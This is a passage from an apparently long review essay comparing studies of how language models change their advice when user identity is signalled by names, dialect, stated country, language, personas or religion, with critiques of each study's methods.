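OpenAI also studied users' names, and its results appear to show the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues generated answers to real ChatGPT requests while varying the user's name, and found no significant differences in quality between racial groups or between men and women. OpenAI reports that harmful stereotypes appeared in around 0.1% of cases overall and accounted for less than 1% of the differences that names caused.

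The two studies asked different questions. Pawar and colleagues counted every lean towards a culture. Eloundou and colleagues counted only differences that a model judge considered harmful stereotypes, and then subtracted the ones that chance would produce:

Net rate = (rate of pairs that fit the stereotype) − (rate of pairs that reverse it)

The subtraction is needed because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a request for project ideas gets education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the woman will get engineering and the man education, so the net rate is zero.

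The requests differed as well. Pawar and colleagues chose questions where culture could easily enter the answer, while OpenAI's overall figure comes from a random sample of chats, including many where a name is unlikely to matter. An assistant that suggested Korean food to every Korean user who asked about dinner would score highly on the first test but could score near zero on the second, because few chats are about dinner and the judge might not consider the suggestion harmful. OpenAI also chose names to suggest four American racial groups rather than 30 nationalities.

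The studies agree where they overlap. Harmful racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes in OpenAI's data, but Eloundou and colleagues mention restaurant recommendations as an exception, because the model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. In travel, stereotype ratings were also slightly higher for race than for gender.

OpenAI's low rates are less certain for Hispanic names than for Black or Asian names. When the judge compared answers for Hispanic and White names, its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34, compared with 0.67 for Black and White names and 0.75 for Asian and White names. The judge may have missed stereotypes about Hispanic users that people would have noticed, or flagged some that they wouldn't have.

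### Replacing a nationality with a name

Neither of these studies compares a name with the nationality it suggests. Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, do so with BBQ, an established test of stereotyping. One of its questions describes two homes for sale, one owned by an Indian family and one by an Iraqi family, and asks which is hard to sell because it smells. Nothing in the text settles this, so the right answer is "unknown". The researchers replaced the nationalities with first names, in this case Santhosh and Hussein, and measured how many of the errors remained:

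Error retention = (error rate with names) / (error rate with nationalities)

GPT-4o retained 68% of its errors on the ambiguous questions, but it made few to begin with, and its error rate fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. Claude Haiku, the weakest model tested, answered wrongly about 60% of the time in both versions and retained 96% of its errors.

When the model makes an error, it can pick the family that fits the stereotype or the other one. Pelosio and colleagues' unscaled bias score is 2p − 1, where p is the share of errors that match the stereotype, so a score of 0 means that errors go equally in both directions. GPT-4o scored 0.676 when the question stated the families' nationalities (about 84% of errors matched the stereotype) and 0.156 when it used names instead (about 58%). Its main bias score, which also takes the error rate into account, fell from 0.035 to 0.006.

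The names therefore removed much more of the stereotyping than the 68% suggests. This fits the suspicion that stated cues bring out stereotypes more than implied ones do, but the evidence is indirect. The questions are about other people, not the user, and names may have a weaker effect just because they don't reliably identify a nationality.

### Two cues for the same group can disagree

Two papers from January 2026 ran large-scale tests, and both found that names, dialect and stated race change a model's answers in different ways, not just by different amounts. This suggests that the three cues don't all lead the model to the same idea of the user.

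*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, by Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, uses 14.8 million prompts that ask GPT-5.2 and two small open models for advice on whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether something is illegal. The researchers chose questions where race and gender shouldn't affect the answer. They signalled race with a first name, a label stating it, a past conversation with a real person from the group or, for Black users only, a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English.

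*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's identity across seven models, including GPT-4o mini. Four cues gave the user's name or stated their group, either in the user's own message or in the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the chat. The other two were past conversations, written either by real people or by a language model. Ten types of user, differing in gender, race or age, each asked 1,666 questions about health, money, law, politics and personal conflicts. The models gave over 10 million answers.

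At first sight, the two papers disagree about how similar the cues are. Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, while Tonneau and colleagues report some as low as 0.49. But they correlated different things. Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question. If every cue leads to "yes" for chest pain and "no" for a paper cut, the answers will correlate strongly even if the cues do nothing. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the default for each question:

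Shift = (answer with the cue) − (answer with no cue)

They then checked whether two cues shifted the same questions in the same way. These are the average correlations for cues that signal the same race:

| Cues compared | Correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Past conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and stated labels | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
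| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

Even these figures probably overstate how much the cues have in common as signals of race. The names and labels both appeared in a note marked as the assistant's memory, so some of the 0.84 may come from that shared format. When the researchers changed the race a cue signalled but kept the type of cue the same, the shifts in answers correlated at 0.98. A typically Black name and a typically White one changed the answers in nearly the same way, so most of the change came from adding a name at all.

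The differences between Black and White users that remained were often small, and their direction depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, including GPT-5.2's legal advice, outcomes on the same questions were significantly better for Black users with one cue and for White users with another. A researcher who tested race with a single cue would get a different direction from the one most cues agree on about a third of the time.

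Weeber and colleagues found similar reversals. They looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and characteristic:

| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Past conversation with a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Group stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

For seven of the nine combinations in the middle row, no other cue produced the same pattern of differences. Past conversations often led to lower scores for White users and higher scores for Black users. Stating the user's race reversed this on two of the tasks: judging people's behaviour in posts from a Reddit forum and writing about political issues.

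A statement in the user's own message had the broadest effects by far. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat it as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer, even if the next question is unrelated. Some of the significant effects were also large. When users stated their age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older groups and told them to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often. Some of that may be sensible, since older people tend to have more experience and more health problems.

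The effect of a cue also depends on where it appears. Eloundou and colleagues supplied the same names through ChatGPT's memory and through its custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly twice as common when the names came through memory.

### Why they disagree

One reason is that some cues give the model very little of the information researchers expect them to. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from each prompt. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from the label, 8.6% to 35.6% from names, depending on the list, 9.7% from dialect, and less than 2% from past conversations. It usually answered "unknown" when there was no cue, while the two smaller models assumed nearly everyone was White.

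The other reason is that each cue changes more than the user's implied background. Dialect changes the wording of the question, and a past conversation adds length, a topic and a tone. OLMo-2, one of the small models, never guessed that a user who wrote in African American Vernacular English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. It must have been responding to something in the wording, since there's no sign that it inferred a race.

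Tonneau and colleagues also tested how well several features predicted the answers. Text difficulty, based on word and sentence length, was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of model and task. The race the model guessed was significant in seven, and in those it had more influence than the race the cue was meant to signal.

The name Mohammed could stand for a North African, a Briton or a Black American, depending on the study. Pawar and colleagues' data list it as popular in both Morocco and Egypt, and answers to users called Mohammed leaned towards Morocco in 6.9% of cases and Egypt in 5.0%. Pelosio and colleagues point out that it is now one of the most commonly registered names in the United Kingdom. One of the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used to represent Black American men includes the spelling Mohammad.

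Mohammed is also typically a Muslim name, and its popularity for newborns in Britain suggests that someone there with the name is fairly young. Names can convey social class too, which Tonneau and colleagues note has long been a problem for studies of hiring discrimination. If an assistant leaves wine out of a dinner menu for Mohammed, it may be responding to his presumed religion. If it suggests a low salary, that could reflect assumptions about his age, class or ethnicity. A researcher who attributed both responses to his being Moroccan would misidentify the cause, and an assistant that assumed he was Moroccan in order to help him would often be mistaken.

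### What real conversations add

Kantharuban and colleagues tested models from 2024, using prompts that contained deliberately stereotypical details. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used over 34,000 real conversations between people and language models. They added unrelated questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of each conversation and gave the result to three open models, the newest being Qwen3.6 27B.

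The differences between groups were tiny. Where they were statistically significant, the recommended salaries for the two most different groups were $342 apart on average and never more than $883 apart. On the yes-or-no questions, the gap between the most different groups was at most two or three answers in 50. Individual conversations mattered far more, with differences of up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points in the other areas.

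Much of this variation came from what people had been talking about. Salary recommendations were higher for people who had discussed luxury travel and lower for people who had discussed budgeting or looking for a job. People who had talked about pets were more often told to see a doctor.

These topics partly indicate which group a person belongs to. Younger people talk more about job searches, which helps explain why they get slightly lower salary recommendations. People in Europe and the Americas talk more about pets, and so get more advice to see a doctor for the same symptoms. A model can therefore treat groups differently without recognising them. Even Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, did no better than always guessing the largest group when identifying people's age, education, ethnicity, religion or marital status from the conversations. It did better only on gender and English proficiency.

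Topic doesn't fully explain the differences between groups, though. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical models, the influence of users' characteristics fell by only about 15%.

This makes Kantharuban and colleagues' results look like an upper estimate for ordinary chats, where people seldom mention several stereotypical details at once. But the newer experiments don't overturn those results, because they used questions about salaries and symptoms, which leave less room for culture than neighbourhoods do, and unusual conversations, such as a question about burial benefits straight after a discussion of a cat. A user who talks about their church for an hour and then asks where to live could still get a very different answer.

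### Why names change dinner more than temperature

Implied cues changed which foods, clothing and neighbourhoods models suggested, but models often failed to use such cues for units of measurement in CAPRI and health customs in CCBENCH. This may be because the tasks require different amounts of work.

Korean names are associated with Korean dishes in the text that models learn from. Those dishes are possible answers to a question about dinner, so a model can suggest bibimbap without working out that the user is Korean. French names have no such link with thermometers, so to tailor advice about a thermometer, the model has to infer the user's background and then act on it. Health advice also requires both steps.

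This would explain why OLMo-2 could respond to a dialect without recognising the group that uses it. It also fits the gap between neighbourhoods and universities, because an amenity directly suggests a neighbourhood, while a hobby has little bearing on where to study.

But no experiment has tested the idea directly, and some of the apparent difference between tasks could come from how answers were scored or how strong the cues were. Pawar and colleagues counted any lean towards a culture, whereas CAPRI and CCBENCH set stricter standards, so the food questions may have been easier to score on. The neighbourhood prompts also used exceptionally stereotypical associations.

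A fair test would give one model the same name, say Antoine, in questions about dinner, a thermometer and a sore back. It would also ask the model where Antoine is from, and have French people judge all three kinds of answer by the same standard. Researchers could then compare the name with a stated country:

Relative effect = (score with the name − score with no cue) / (score with the country − score with no cue)

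If the interpretation is right, the relative effect should be largest for dinner, even though the model identifies Antoine as French equally well in all three cases. Telling the model to infer the user's background before answering should then help a lot with the thermometer and make little difference to dinner. If the relative effects are about the same, the contrast between earlier studies probably came from their cues and scoring.

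## Family, marriage and work dilemmas: country label, local language and persona compared

In dilemmas about parents, marriage and work, users often want one thing while the people around them expect another, so the right amount of cultural adaptation is much harder to define than for a question about dinner. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an April 2026 audit by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, compares the effects of a stated country and the local language on ten such dilemmas.

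In one dilemma, a student is failing the degree their parents took out loans to pay for. In another, a woman's husband expects her to give up her career six months after the wedding. Others concern an arranged match, an unhappy marriage, an eldest child with a job offer abroad, a manager's bad decision, a dismissive doctor, a relative who is harming people, a religious event that clashes with a career opportunity, and a family that considers therapy shameful. Each ends with the question of what the user should do.

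### Four versions of each dilemma

Jeripity Venkata put the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four versions. For an Indian user, they were:

| Version | Language | Country label |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | English | None |
| Language alone | Hindi | None |
| Language and label | Hindi | "I am from India" |
| Label alone | English | "I am from India" |

The baseline, which represented the United States, ran once for each model and dilemma. The other three versions each ran for nine more countries, giving (1 + 9 × 3) × 10 × 3 = 840 answers.

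Two model judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores and compared the result with the World Values Survey, after converting each country's average answer on a chosen question to the same scale:

Gap = (average score from the judges) − (survey score)

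In the paper's example, a woman's husband wants her to stop working. If a model's advice to an Indian user scores 3.9 and the survey score is 2.08, the gap is 3.9 − 2.08 = +1.82, so the advice is much more individualist than Indians' survey answers. The average gap was +0.76 across all the answers, +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini.

### The label has more effect than the language

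The comparison between versions depends only on the judges, not on the survey. The audit reports it as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Negative numbers mean the advice became more collectivist than the baseline, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Language alone | Label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | −0.750 (−1.42 to −0.18) | −1.211 (−1.86 to −0.72) |
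| Claude | −0.388 (−1.13 to 0.27) | −0.546 (−1.35 to 0.13) |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.322 (−1.00 to 0.28) | −0.613 (−1.28 to −0.06) |

The country label and the local language both moved every model's answers towards collectivism, and the label had the larger effect on each model. But the intervals are wide because each model's baseline consists of only ten answers. Both of Claude's intervals include zero, as does GPT-5.4's for language, so the evidence is firm only for both effects on Gemini and the label's effect on GPT-5.4.

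The next table gives the average scores by country for all three models combined. The baseline score was 4.23. The last column gives the average published survey score across the ten dilemmas.

| Country | Language alone | Label alone | Both | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.78 | 3.77 | 2.05 |
| India | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 | 2.22 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 2.76 |
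| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.27 | 3.24 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.87 | 3.34 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 | 3.51 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.63 | 4.11 |
| Average | 3.94 | 3.71 | 3.74 | 3.03 |

Writing in the local language as well as giving the country label did not increase the label's average effect over using it in English. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bram Bulté and Ayla Rigouts Terryn found the same with 63 survey questions, ten models and 11 languages. Asking a model to answer from a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that country's than using the local language did, and combining the two worked no better than asking for that perspective in English.

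Without any country label, Hindi lowered the score by 1.08 points, while the other languages lowered it by 0.13 to 0.33. Among the labels, only "I am from Germany" made the advice more individualist than the baseline. The models seem to shift their advice towards their representation of each country, which isn't always more collectivist than their default.

The judges' instructions named the user's country even when the prompt hadn't, which may have biased the scores. A judge told that the user is Indian might read the same advice as more collectivist. Nigeria allows a partial check because Nigerian users write in English in this experiment, so their "language alone" prompts were identical to the baseline. The scores were nearly the same, at 4.17 and 4.23, although the instructions named Nigeria in one case and the United States in the other. Adding "I am from Nigeria", with no other change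 to the prompt, lowered the score to 3.78. This is the clearest evidence in the audit that a label changes the advice. This comparison can't rule out a bias in how the judges scored Hindi answers, though.

The two judges also scored the answers without seeing the dilemmas, and their scores correlated at only 0.575. If the judges are equally reliable, averaging their scores gives a reliability of about 0.73, which is adequate for comparing large groups of answers. But both judges could agree and still be wrong, and no human scored any of the advice.

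### Did GPT-5.4 ignore the language?

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models respond differently to the prompt's language. When the prompt stated the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.144 points more collectivist (p = 0.017) and Gemini's 0.139 points more individualist (p = 0.034). GPT-5.4's shift of 0.094 points toward individualism wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.097). Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4 as responding to the stated country regardless of language, and calls this "sycophancy to stated identity".

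The data don't support such a clear division. A non-significant result doesn't prove there was no effect, and GPT-5.4's change was about two thirds the size of Gemini's. A common correction for running three tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which makes Claude's result borderline and Gemini's non-significant.

When the prompt didn't name a country, using the local language made Gemini's advice more collectivist, as it did for the other models. The local language made Gemini's advice more individualist only in comparison with an English prompt that named the country.

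### The survey questions don't match the dilemmas

The claim that advice is 0.76 points too individualist depends on survey scores that have serious problems. The audit used five survey questions for the ten dilemmas. It labels the questions authority, gender, divorce, obedience and religion, but at least four of these labels appear to be wrong.

The audit labels Q45 "divorce", but in the World Values Survey (2023) data for Japan, Q45 is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The audit uses Q75 for the woman's career, though the survey's data for Germany list it as a question about confidence in universities. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* classifies the "authority" question as one about trust in institutions and the "obedience" question as one about gender equality.

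The scores suggest that the audit used the wrong data, rather than just mistyping the question numbers. On "divorce", Americans score 2.10 and Indians 2.39, which would make Americans less accepting. On women's careers, Germans score 2.09 and Nigerians 2.40. These rankings would be very surprising for divorce and gender roles but are plausible for respect for authority and confidence in universities.

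The audit's check couldn't have caught this. GPT-4o matched the dilemmas to the five topics and mostly agreed with the author's choices, but agreeing that an arranged marriage is related to divorce doesn't show that Q45 is about divorce.

The example of the Indian woman also uses the wrong score for India. The 2.08 is India's average across all five questions, but its score on the question used for her dilemma is 1.00. The audit's own method should therefore give a gap of +2.9, and even that gap would compare advice about a woman's job with Indians' confidence in universities.

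The conversion to a 1–5 scale is doubtful too. According to the audit, a score of 5.00 means a country's average answer is at the end of the question's response scale. Japan has 5.00 on Q45, but 16.7% of Japanese respondents chose the middle option and 1.8% the opposite end, which would put Japan at about 4.6. The audit probably stretched the scale so that the most extreme country scored 5. If so, subtracting one score from the other has no clear meaning, because a survey score of 5 means "more than other countries" and a judge's 5 means "strongly individualist".

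Even these scores don't support some of the published conclusions. The audit reports the largest gaps for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82), and concludes that models do worst where the cultural distance is widest. But its figures imply gaps of about +1.2 for Russia and China and +0.9 for Brazil, all larger than India's, and a gap of +0.65 for the United States. If advice to Americans is nearly as "too individualist" as advice to everyone else, the average gap is poor evidence of a bias against other cultures in particular.

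The ranking of topics has the same weakness. The audit finds the most individualist advice, relative to the survey, on women's careers (+1.85) and arranged marriage (about +1.8), while advice on challenging a manager was slightly too deferential (−0.26). But the survey questions used for careers and marriage measure other things, so these numbers can't show which topics have the most bias. IHSN, an international catalogue of household surveys, lists better questions from the same wave, on whether it is a problem if women earn more than their husbands and whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent.

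### Is the advice to Japanese users a caricature?

Japan is the only country where the advice was more group-oriented than the survey score, by 0.43 points on average. The gap was −0.33 for Claude, −0.18 for GPT-5.4 and −0.79 for Gemini. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. If that's right, it is a case of caricature. The baseline score of 4.23 was close to Japan's survey score of 4.11, and stating the country lowered the advice score to 3.50, which made the fit worse.

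The rival explanation is that the survey questions make Japan look far more individualist than it is on the matters in the dilemmas. Japan's survey score is 5.00, the maximum, for four of the ten dilemmas, so the models' answers to those four couldn't have been too individualist. Two of these scores come from the question about respect for authority, and two from the question about the importance of religion. One of the religion-based scores is used for the dilemma about therapy. Because Japanese people aren't very religious, an answer that scored 4.5 for firmly telling a Japanese user to see a therapist would count as too collectivist.

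Removing the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers left a gap of −0.48, which the audit presents as evidence that the result is robust. But the remaining dilemmas included the two that rely on religion.

The respect-for-authority question also gives little support to the idea that models are out of date. In the 2019 survey, 80.6% of Japanese respondents said that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing. The figure was 82.2% in the 2005 survey, as catalogued by IHSN, so this isn't a recent change that the models could have missed. People can also dislike greater respect for authority and still care a great deal about what their parents think of a marriage.

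Japan stands out because of its survey score, not the advice. Averaged over the three versions, the advice scored 3.68 for Japanese, 3.65 for Chinese and 3.69 for Mexican users.

Other evidence is consistent with the stereotype explanation. *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2024) used a different measure, the psychologist Geert Hofstede's national scores. Japan and the United States have similar scores for individualism, yet five older models mostly gave collectivist advice for Japan and individualist advice for the United States. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that models' survey answers lean towards the values of four countries, including Japan, so a model that becomes more "Japanese" on request could easily overshoot. Stereotyping is a reasonable guess, but the audit's questions can't establish it.

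### A better match could be worse advice

Even with the right survey questions, closing the gap wouldn't necessarily improve the advice. The user in the therapy dilemma has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and a doctor has recommended treatment. Nigeria's survey score for this dilemma is 1.09, and an answer that matched it would put the family's wishes almost entirely first, which here means not going to therapy.

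The users also say what they want. The woman writes that she doesn't want to give up her career, and the student has worked seriously on something else for years. Advice that gives weight to these wishes will look individualist to a judge, particularly one that hasn't read the dilemma.

The dilemmas contain strong cultural hints in every version, including the baseline. The student's family faces "humiliation in the community", the eldest child has a duty to stay, and objecting to a senior colleague is disrespectful. An American could write any of these, but together they suggest a society where family and rank matter a lot. The audit therefore measures how much a label or a language adds to these hints, and its baseline can't show how the models would respond without them.

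This may also explain why the label had only a moderate effect. A model that had already taken the family's expectations into account would have less reason to change its advice when told the user is Nigerian. Alternatively, the model may infer from the label that these expectations are normal where the user lives, not just one family's demands. Testing each dilemma without the cultural hints would help distinguish between these explanations.

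### Asking the model to be from the country

The audit used labels for the user but gave the model no personas. Kharchenko and colleagues compared personas with local languages for 36 countries, using 250 dilemmas, 50 for each of five of Hofstede's dimensions. Their strongly worded persona prompt told the model to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from the country. Each prompt made the model choose between two options, such as protecting the family by taking a medicine that causes constant pain, or refusing the medicine.

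For individualism, they measured the correlation between a country's score and the share of individualist advice:

| Model | Persona | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Command R+ | 0.46 | −0.13 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Personas worked much better than language for the three weaker models, but not for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On the other dimensions, the correlations were often close to zero or negative for both methods. For example, when GPT-4 was given a persona, its advice on hierarchy correlated negatively with the countries' scores (−0.49).

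In one published example, such a persona made Llama 3 sound like a caricature of an Italian but barely changed its advice. Asked whether squabbling children should compete or negotiate for toys, the model with the persona recommended talking things over, in an answer that began "Amico mio!" and continued in mock-archaic English sprinkled with Italian. When asked in Italian without a persona, it also recommended talking things over, in an excitable but more ordinary style.

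*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* is the most direct comparison of all three cues on recent models, though it uses survey questions and not dilemmas. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues asked each model the questions in the local language, either alone, with "I am from [country]", or with an instruction to answer as if from that country. In a fourth version, the model predicted how someone from the country would answer. They measured how much closer each version came to the real answers than the model's plain English answer did:

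Improvement = (distance of the English answer from the survey) − (distance of the new answer from the survey)

| Model | Language alone | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

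Using the local language worked worst for every model, and for three of the four it moved the answers slightly away from local opinion. Stating the user's country helped a little more, but for GPT-5.4, whose answers started 0.343 away from the survey results, it removed only about 2% of that distance. The persona did at least as well as the country label throughout.

The country label's small effect isn't necessarily a failure, since users who state their country aren't asking the model to imitate their compatriots. But GPT-5.4 could evidently predict local opinions better than its advice reflected them, so it left some relevant information unused when the user only stated a country.

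### Writing in Korean, or in English as a Korean speaker

Researchers sometimes use a "native speaker" persona as an easy substitute for working in another language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested whether the persona produces the same advice as working in the language. The study used 13 languages, including English, and 600 real questions from an English-language forum about interpersonal skills, divided equally among work, friends, relationships and family. The eight models included GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and smaller open-weight models from Google and Alibaba.

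In the native-language version, the model received the question translated into another language, answered in that language and then translated its answer into English for analysis. In the persona version, it received the original English question with the sentence "You are a native Korean speaker", or the equivalent for another language, and answered in English. The baseline was the English question with no persona.

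In one example, a user's boyfriend always responds to feedback by saying he didn't mean to. When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When it answered in English in the persona of a Korean speaker, it suggested a much firmer speech about taking responsibility, which warned that otherwise "we're not solving anything". When Won and Hu made the model choose a general approach, it chose an indirect one in Korean and confrontation in the persona version.

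### Warmer words, less practical help

Across all the questions, a word-counting program found more positive and friendly words in the persona answers than in the native-language answers. But GPT-4o rated the persona answers as less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings. An answer can contain many friendly words without seeming warm to someone who reads all of it.

GPT-4o also rated the answers on eight kinds of practical guidance, such as planning what to do, solving problems and anticipating consequences. Overall, native-language answers scored 0.54 standard deviations below the baseline of simply asking in English, and persona answers scored 0.98 below it.

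This finding depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Native language | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.46 | −0.51 |
| GPT-4o | −0.34 | −1.30 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | −0.57 | −1.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.75 | −1.39 |

The persona made a large difference to GPT-4o and the open-weight models but very little to GPT-5.5, and Claude gave slightly more guidance with the persona than in the native language. People using the strongest models may therefore hardly notice this problem. All the prompts asked for only a direct answer, without explanation, which probably made the advice less detailed than what an ordinary user would get.

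Translation could also affect the ratings, since only the native-language answers were translated. Won and Hu repeated the analysis using only the best-translated questions, and separately with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The loss of practical guidance remained in both cases, except that Claude Sonnet 5's ratings showed no clear change in one of the eight kinds. Both checks still used answers translated into English, so small differences in style deserve some caution.

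### Which way the persona moves the advice

The forced choice avoids most of that problem because the model picks one of three English labels. Confrontation means raising the matter directly with the other person or someone in authority, and disengagement means stepping back. Redirection covers indirect approaches such as mediation, compromise or a different way of communicating.

| Version | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
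|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Native language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| Persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

Both the persona and the native language made the advice less confrontational than the English baseline, but the persona's effect was only about a third as large.

Won and Hu also gave the models the translated question and asked for an answer in English. Confrontation fell to 30.1%, so most of the change came from the language of the question rather than the language of the answer. When they translated the question into the other language and back into English, confrontation instead rose slightly, to 35.4%. This makes it unlikely that the translations had simply lost the details that made confrontation seem appropriate.

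The gap between the methods was largest for Japanese, Korean and Chinese, where models chose confrontation 23.0% of the time in the native language and 28.0% with the persona. Among topics, the gap was largest for romantic relationships (36.6% and 42.0%) and smallest for work (23.8% and 24.7%).

The strongest models gave about as much practical guidance in the native language as with the persona, but their recommendations differed the most between the two. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation 19.3% of the time in the native language and 30.4% with the persona, while GPT-5.5 chose it 29.4% and 36.8% of the time. The difference was at most three percentage points for each of the five open-weight models, two of which chose confrontation slightly more often in the native language.

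Differences in wording probably explain much of why these results seem to conflict with the earlier comparisons, in which a label or persona usually had more effect than language. "You are a native Korean speaker" also describes millions of people outside Korea, and gives little indication of how a model's advice about a quarrel should change. Being "proudly and thoroughly" from Korea is a much stronger hint. The outcomes measured also differ, since someone can confront a boyfriend for the sake of the relationship, and avoiding a colleague can be entirely self-interested. No experiment has yet tested a user's stated country, the local language and a persona on the same models and dilemmas.

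Won and Hu didn't check either version against what real speakers of these languages would advise. The softer Korean answer may be closer to what a Korean friend would say, or it may reflect a habit of the model when it writes Korean. The questions also come from an English-language forum, so a Korean with the same boyfriend might have described the problem differently or asked about something else.

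## When the user or client has a stated religion

An assistant can learn more about what a user is allowed to do from "I am Muslim" or "I am Hindu" than from "I am from Korea", because many religions have binding rules about food, marriage or money. Advice that breaks a rule the user keeps is useless to them. But believers vary widely in how much they observe, and some people name a religion mainly because their family belongs to it.

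People who state their religion, like people who state their country, aren't always asking for advice tailored to it. Someone who writes "I'm Catholic and my marriage is failing" may want to know what the Church teaches about annulment, or may just be explaining why their mother is upset.

### A Muslim user asks about a mortgage

Suppose a user writes, "I'm Muslim and I'm buying my first flat. Should I get a fixed-rate or a variable-rate mortgage?" Many Muslims believe that Islam forbids interest, and some banks offer alternatives. In a *murabaha*, the bank buys the flat and resells it to the customer at a higher price, payable in instalments.

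Suppose a bank buys a flat for £200,000 and resells it for £290,000, payable over 20 years at about £1,208 a month. An ordinary £200,000 loan at 4% would cost about £1,212 a month over the same period. The payments are nearly the same, but the contracts differ. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives late payment as an example. Under a widely used set of Islamic finance standards, the penalty goes to charity and doesn't compound, while the American rules the paper cites allow late fees and further interest.

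The assistant could respond to the user's religion in several ways:

- *Relevant adaptation* changes the facts or options in the advice. The assistant compares fixed and variable rates, then mentions that interest-free plans exist and what they cost.
- *Decoration* adds religious language but leaves the advice as it was. The assistant quotes the Quran on prudence, then compares the rates as it would for anyone.
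- *Presumption* treats a guess about the user's beliefs as a fact. The assistant assumes that the user will refuse to pay interest and discusses only Islamic products, although the question was about interest rates.

### Religion in financial emails

Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, studied how models use religion in financial advice. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write a short email from a financial adviser to a client about the importance of investing in global stocks, buying a house or buying life insurance. For the adviser and the client each, the prompt specified Christian, Muslim, Hindu or no religion, making 16 pairings. Three researchers in the United States and Japan each ran every prompt in May or June 2025, producing 432 emails.

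Religious framing was explicit in 73% of ChatGPT's emails, 83% of Gemini's and 72% of Grok's, which used words such as "halal", "stewardship" or "dharma". Other emails only hinted at religion, for example by mentioning "growing blessings". Only 15% of ChatGPT's emails, 13% of Gemini's and 18% of Grok's had no religious framing.

The models used religious framing only when at least one of the two people had a stated religion. It appeared in none of the 27 emails where neither did, and in about nine in ten of the others.

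Khan and colleagues call all of this framing bias, but their count combines relevant adaptation with decoration. Offering a Muslim client a Sharia-compliant fund counts in the same way as quoting the Bible to a Christian. A more detailed coding of the emails helps to separate them:

| Feature | Emails | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moral or religious reasons to buy, such as duty | 337 | 78% |
| Terms from a particular tradition, such as "halal" | 232 | 54% |
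| Religious greeting | 90 | 21% |
| Scripture quoted or cited | 58 | 13% |

Scripture, the most obvious decoration, was therefore much less common than moral framing.

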